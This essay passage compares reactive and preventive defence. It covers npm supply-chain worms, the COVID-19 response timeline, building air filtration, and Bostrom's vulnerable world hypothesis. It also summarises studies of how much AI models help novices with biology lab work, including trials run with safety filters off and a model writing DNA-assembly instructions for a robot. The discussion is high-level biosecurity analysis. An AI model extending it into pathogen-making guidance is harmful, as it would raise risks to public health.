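The two billion figure is the number of downloads these packages normally get, not the number of people who installed the worm. Unit 42 saw ChainDrop run in only ten separate environments. The company sees only part of the internet, so the true number is surely higher, but the gap between the two figures suggests that early removal prevented a great deal of harm.

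How much a quick discovery helps depends on how often the package is downloaded. On 8 October researchers found a malicious release of a Tensorlake tool about 11 minutes after it was published, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The tool gets about 12,000 downloads a week, which averages around 13 in 11 minutes. One of the TanStack packages gets 12.7 million a week, which averages about 25,000 in the 20 minutes before discovery, though many of those would have been for older versions.

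GitHub, which runs npm, responded by changing its defaults. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would no longer run a package's installation scripts unless the developer had approved them. These scripts had let the worm start as soon as someone installed a package. In July, GitHub also made its automatic update tool wait before proposing newly published versions.

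Waiting works by slowing the spread. If every developer waited 24 hours before installing a new version, the worm would need at least a day to pass from one developer to the next, while researchers have recently found malicious versions within minutes. They don't need to wait for victims, because they examine new packages as they appear. But the same wait would delay an urgent fix, and the new defaults in npm 12, which came out four weeks before ChainDrop struck, protect only people who have upgraded.

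Responders also have to act in the right order. The May version of the worm erased a developer's files if the developer cancelled a stolen credential while the worm was still running.

### Fighting an unknown disease

Biological defence has more steps than software defence, and most of them can't begin until someone has found the pathogen. COVID-19 is the best-documented case of a fast response to a new disease.

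| Step | Time it took for COVID-19 | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Several weeks from the first known illnesses to the first public report, on 31 December 2019 | Doctors and local health officials |
| Identification | 11 more days until scientists published the virus's genome | A few laboratories |
| Tests | Days to publish a method, months to test widely | Laboratories, manufacturers and regulators |
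| Protective equipment | Designs already existed, but many hospitals ran short for months | Manufacturers and stockpile managers |
| Vaccine | 332 days from the genome to the first Pfizer-BioNTech dose outside a trial | Companies, trial volunteers and regulators |
| Vaccination | Another year to reach about half the world's population | Governments and clinics |

The first Glasswing partners' lead of 143 days would not have covered this. Counted from the publication of the genome, it would have ended on 2 June 2020, when the fastest vaccines were still in early trials. An international programme now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be much faster, but if infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed the disease, it would still be too late for most people.

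A lead is also less useful in biology because defenders don't know what to prepare for. A company with early access to a hacking model can search its own programs, and each flaw it finds is one that attackers might have used. Someone with early access to a model that can help design pathogens can't start work on a vaccine without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. The exception is known threats such as smallpox, for which the United States stores enough vaccine for its whole population.

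AI tools that speed up design would save little time unless the later steps also became faster. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome. Trials, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of the following 11 months. Installing a software fix also takes far longer than writing it.

Central control can also cause delay. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty Covid-19 test kits, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. At that spring's doubling rate, cases would grow a thousandfold in a month. A scattered response would have been faster, because many university and hospital laboratories already had the skills and equipment to make a test.

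### Measures that don't depend on a diagnosis

Some protections work against almost any airborne disease. People can install them before an outbreak, one building at a time, so these protections don't depend on a fast reaction.

| Measure | Does it work on an unknown pathogen? | Who can provide it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters | Yes, if it is airborne | Building owners and households | Less help at close range |
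| Far-UVC lamps | Yes, if it is airborne | Building owners | Cost, and some ozone indoors |
| Close-fitting masks | Yes, if it is airborne | Anyone with a supply | People must wear them properly |
| Wastewater monitoring | Only if laboratories sequence everything in the sample | Cities and airports, with specialist laboratories | Gives a warning but doesn't slow the disease |
| Tests | No | Laboratories, usually with official approval | Need the genome |
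| Vaccines | No, with few exceptions | Large manufacturers, after trials and approval | Time |

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at a wavelength that kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In 2022 British and American researchers tested it in a room-sized chamber and reduced airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent. The test did not show whether far-UVC would slow an epidemic in a city, and nobody has yet run the lamps in enough buildings to measure their effect on a real outbreak.

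Even partial protection can slow an outbreak dramatically. In the following example, each infected person infects three others, five days later.

| Reduction in transmission | People each case infects | Doubling time | New cases after 30 days, per original case | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3.2 days | 729 | 3.5 billion |
| 40% | 1.8 | 5.9 days | 34 | About 127,000 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 19 days | 3 | 38 |
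| 67% | 1 | No growth | 1 | 1 |

A 60 per cent reduction in transmission makes a 100-day vaccine useful again, though it doesn't stop the disease. Air filters alone would probably not achieve it. Suppose fresh air replaces the air in a room twice an hour, and a filter has the same effect as four more replacements. The amount of virus in the air falls by two-thirds. If half of all infections happen in rooms with such filters, and infections there fall in proportion, transmission falls by a third. Each case then infects two others instead of three, and 30 days of growth produces 64 new cases instead of 729. Buterin's much larger estimate for his d/acc proposals also counts testing and stronger immunity.

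Decentralised defence works better for filtering than for patching. A school's filters still help if an office has none, so early adopters help even if many people never join them. But building owners can free-ride on one another's filters, so too few will buy them unless governments subsidise or require them.

Wastewater monitoring can also give a city more time to respond, by detecting an outbreak earlier. If a city notices a disease when one person in 10,000 has it instead of one in 1,000, it gains 3.3 doublings, or ten days if cases double every three days. The usual tests look for known genetic sequences, so they would miss a new pathogen. Sequencing all the genetic material in the sewage could reveal one, but it costs more and specialists have to interpret the results.

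### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

The time available for this work depends partly on how soon AI lets more people make dangerous pathogens. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

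The participants worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks. This difference could easily be due to chance.

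AI may still have helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. It is hard to learn from text how healthy cells should look or how to keep a sample clean.

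The low success rates make the main result less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore counts against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models but can't rule out a moderate one.

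A real attacker would face a harder task than the trial's participants, because the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining all the steps together. But a determined attacker might have more time, more practice with AI and better models.

Later results come mostly from tests done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on work that combines biology and programming, the leading models matched or beat human experts. One model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully assembled pieces of DNA.

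The robot result matters because a lack of manual skill was a major obstacle for the beginners. If an attacker can send instructions to an automated laboratory, the large gains seen on computer tasks could carry over to physical work. Companies that rent out such laboratories could help prevent this by checking their customers and orders. No comparable laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody knows how outdated the 5.2 per cent figure is.

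### When one success is enough

A reactive defence fails against harm that spreads faster than the response, harm that can't be repaired afterwards, and harm so great from a single successful attempt that stopping most attempts isn't enough.

| Harm | Faster than people can react? | Permanent? | Is one success a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Yes | No, owners could restart and patch their machines | No |
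| Shai-Hulud | Often | Partly, since owners can replace stolen passwords but can't recover leaked secrets | Rarely |
| Public release of a dangerous model's weights | Yes, once people start copying them | Yes | Depends on what the model can do |
| A deadly, highly contagious engineered disease | Yes, unless measures to slow it are already in place | Yes | Yes |

Reactive defence also depends on learning from failure. Administrators who lived through one worm prepared better for the next, but nobody gets that chance if the first failure is a catastrophe.

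The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument about this problem in 2019, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nearly all the balls have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons didn't need rare materials and large facilities, and anyone could have made one from metal, glass and an electric current.

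His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

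- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- no global authority can reliably solve serious problems of cooperation between states;
- people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Arithmetic shows why the third feature matters. If a million people could cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one tries that year. If the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, the annual risk of a catastrophe falls to 1 per cent, but the risk over 50 years is still 39 per cent.

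Bostrom also describes dangers that involve no murderous individual. A new weapon might give states a reason to strike first, or millions of people might each gain from small acts that together ruin the climate. An experiment might also have a disastrous effect that nobody foresaw.

He considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, building extremely effective policing that acts before a crime, and creating strong global governance. He doubts the first two could go far enough on their own. A few dangerous technologies might be worth blocking, but stopping research in general would be very costly and hard to enforce, and no programme of education would reach every would-be killer. That leaves policing for dangerous individuals and global governance for conflicts between states.

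To show how far the policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Computers would screen the recordings, and officials would examine anything suspicious. He doesn't claim that anyone should build this system now or that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

### Objections to Bostrom's remedies

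Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, that a government could use such powers to make its rule permanent. He warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which building the system creates a risk even if its builders never mean to misuse it. A permanent world tyranny would share two of the dangers of his black balls, since nobody could undo it and one successful seizure of power would be enough to establish it. Independent courts and divided control could lower the risk, but they would have to keep working for as long as the system existed.

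Mass surveillance might also anger or humiliate some people into becoming the kind of people it is meant to catch. And it would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 800 of the world's eight billion people are planning a catastrophe. A system that detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would produce about eight million false alarms and 792 real ones. Officials would have to investigate roughly 10,000 innocent people for each plotter they found, and the system would still miss eight plotters.

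Other critics question the hypothesis itself. Whether an invention is a black ball depends on what defences exist when it arrives, and filters in every building might make a devastating pathogen containable. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but that history offers little guidance because only survivors can observe it. Nielsen (2023) opens a discussion of the hypothesis with a 1978 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan considers the lack of contact with other civilisations. Sagan thought it premature to conclude that technical civilisations destroy themselves.

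Helen Toner prefers adaptation to nonproliferation partly to avoid this kind of surveillance. Bostrom asks what happens if adaptation can't work, and it plainly couldn't against some imaginable weapons, such as his hypothetical home-made nuclear bomb. The choice between their positions depends mainly on whether adaptation would also fail against any real technology. Biology is the most worrying candidate, but there is considerable room to adapt through cleaner air, better masks and faster vaccines.

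Governments also have options that are much less intrusive than watching everyone. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from a limited number of companies, which can check the sequences and the customers before making anything. Like filtering by the largest internet providers, this requires action from a few organisations and protects people who do nothing. It also requires far less information about ordinary people than making everyone wear a camera. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and buyers could avoid suppliers altogether by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories, unless manufacturers build the checks into them.
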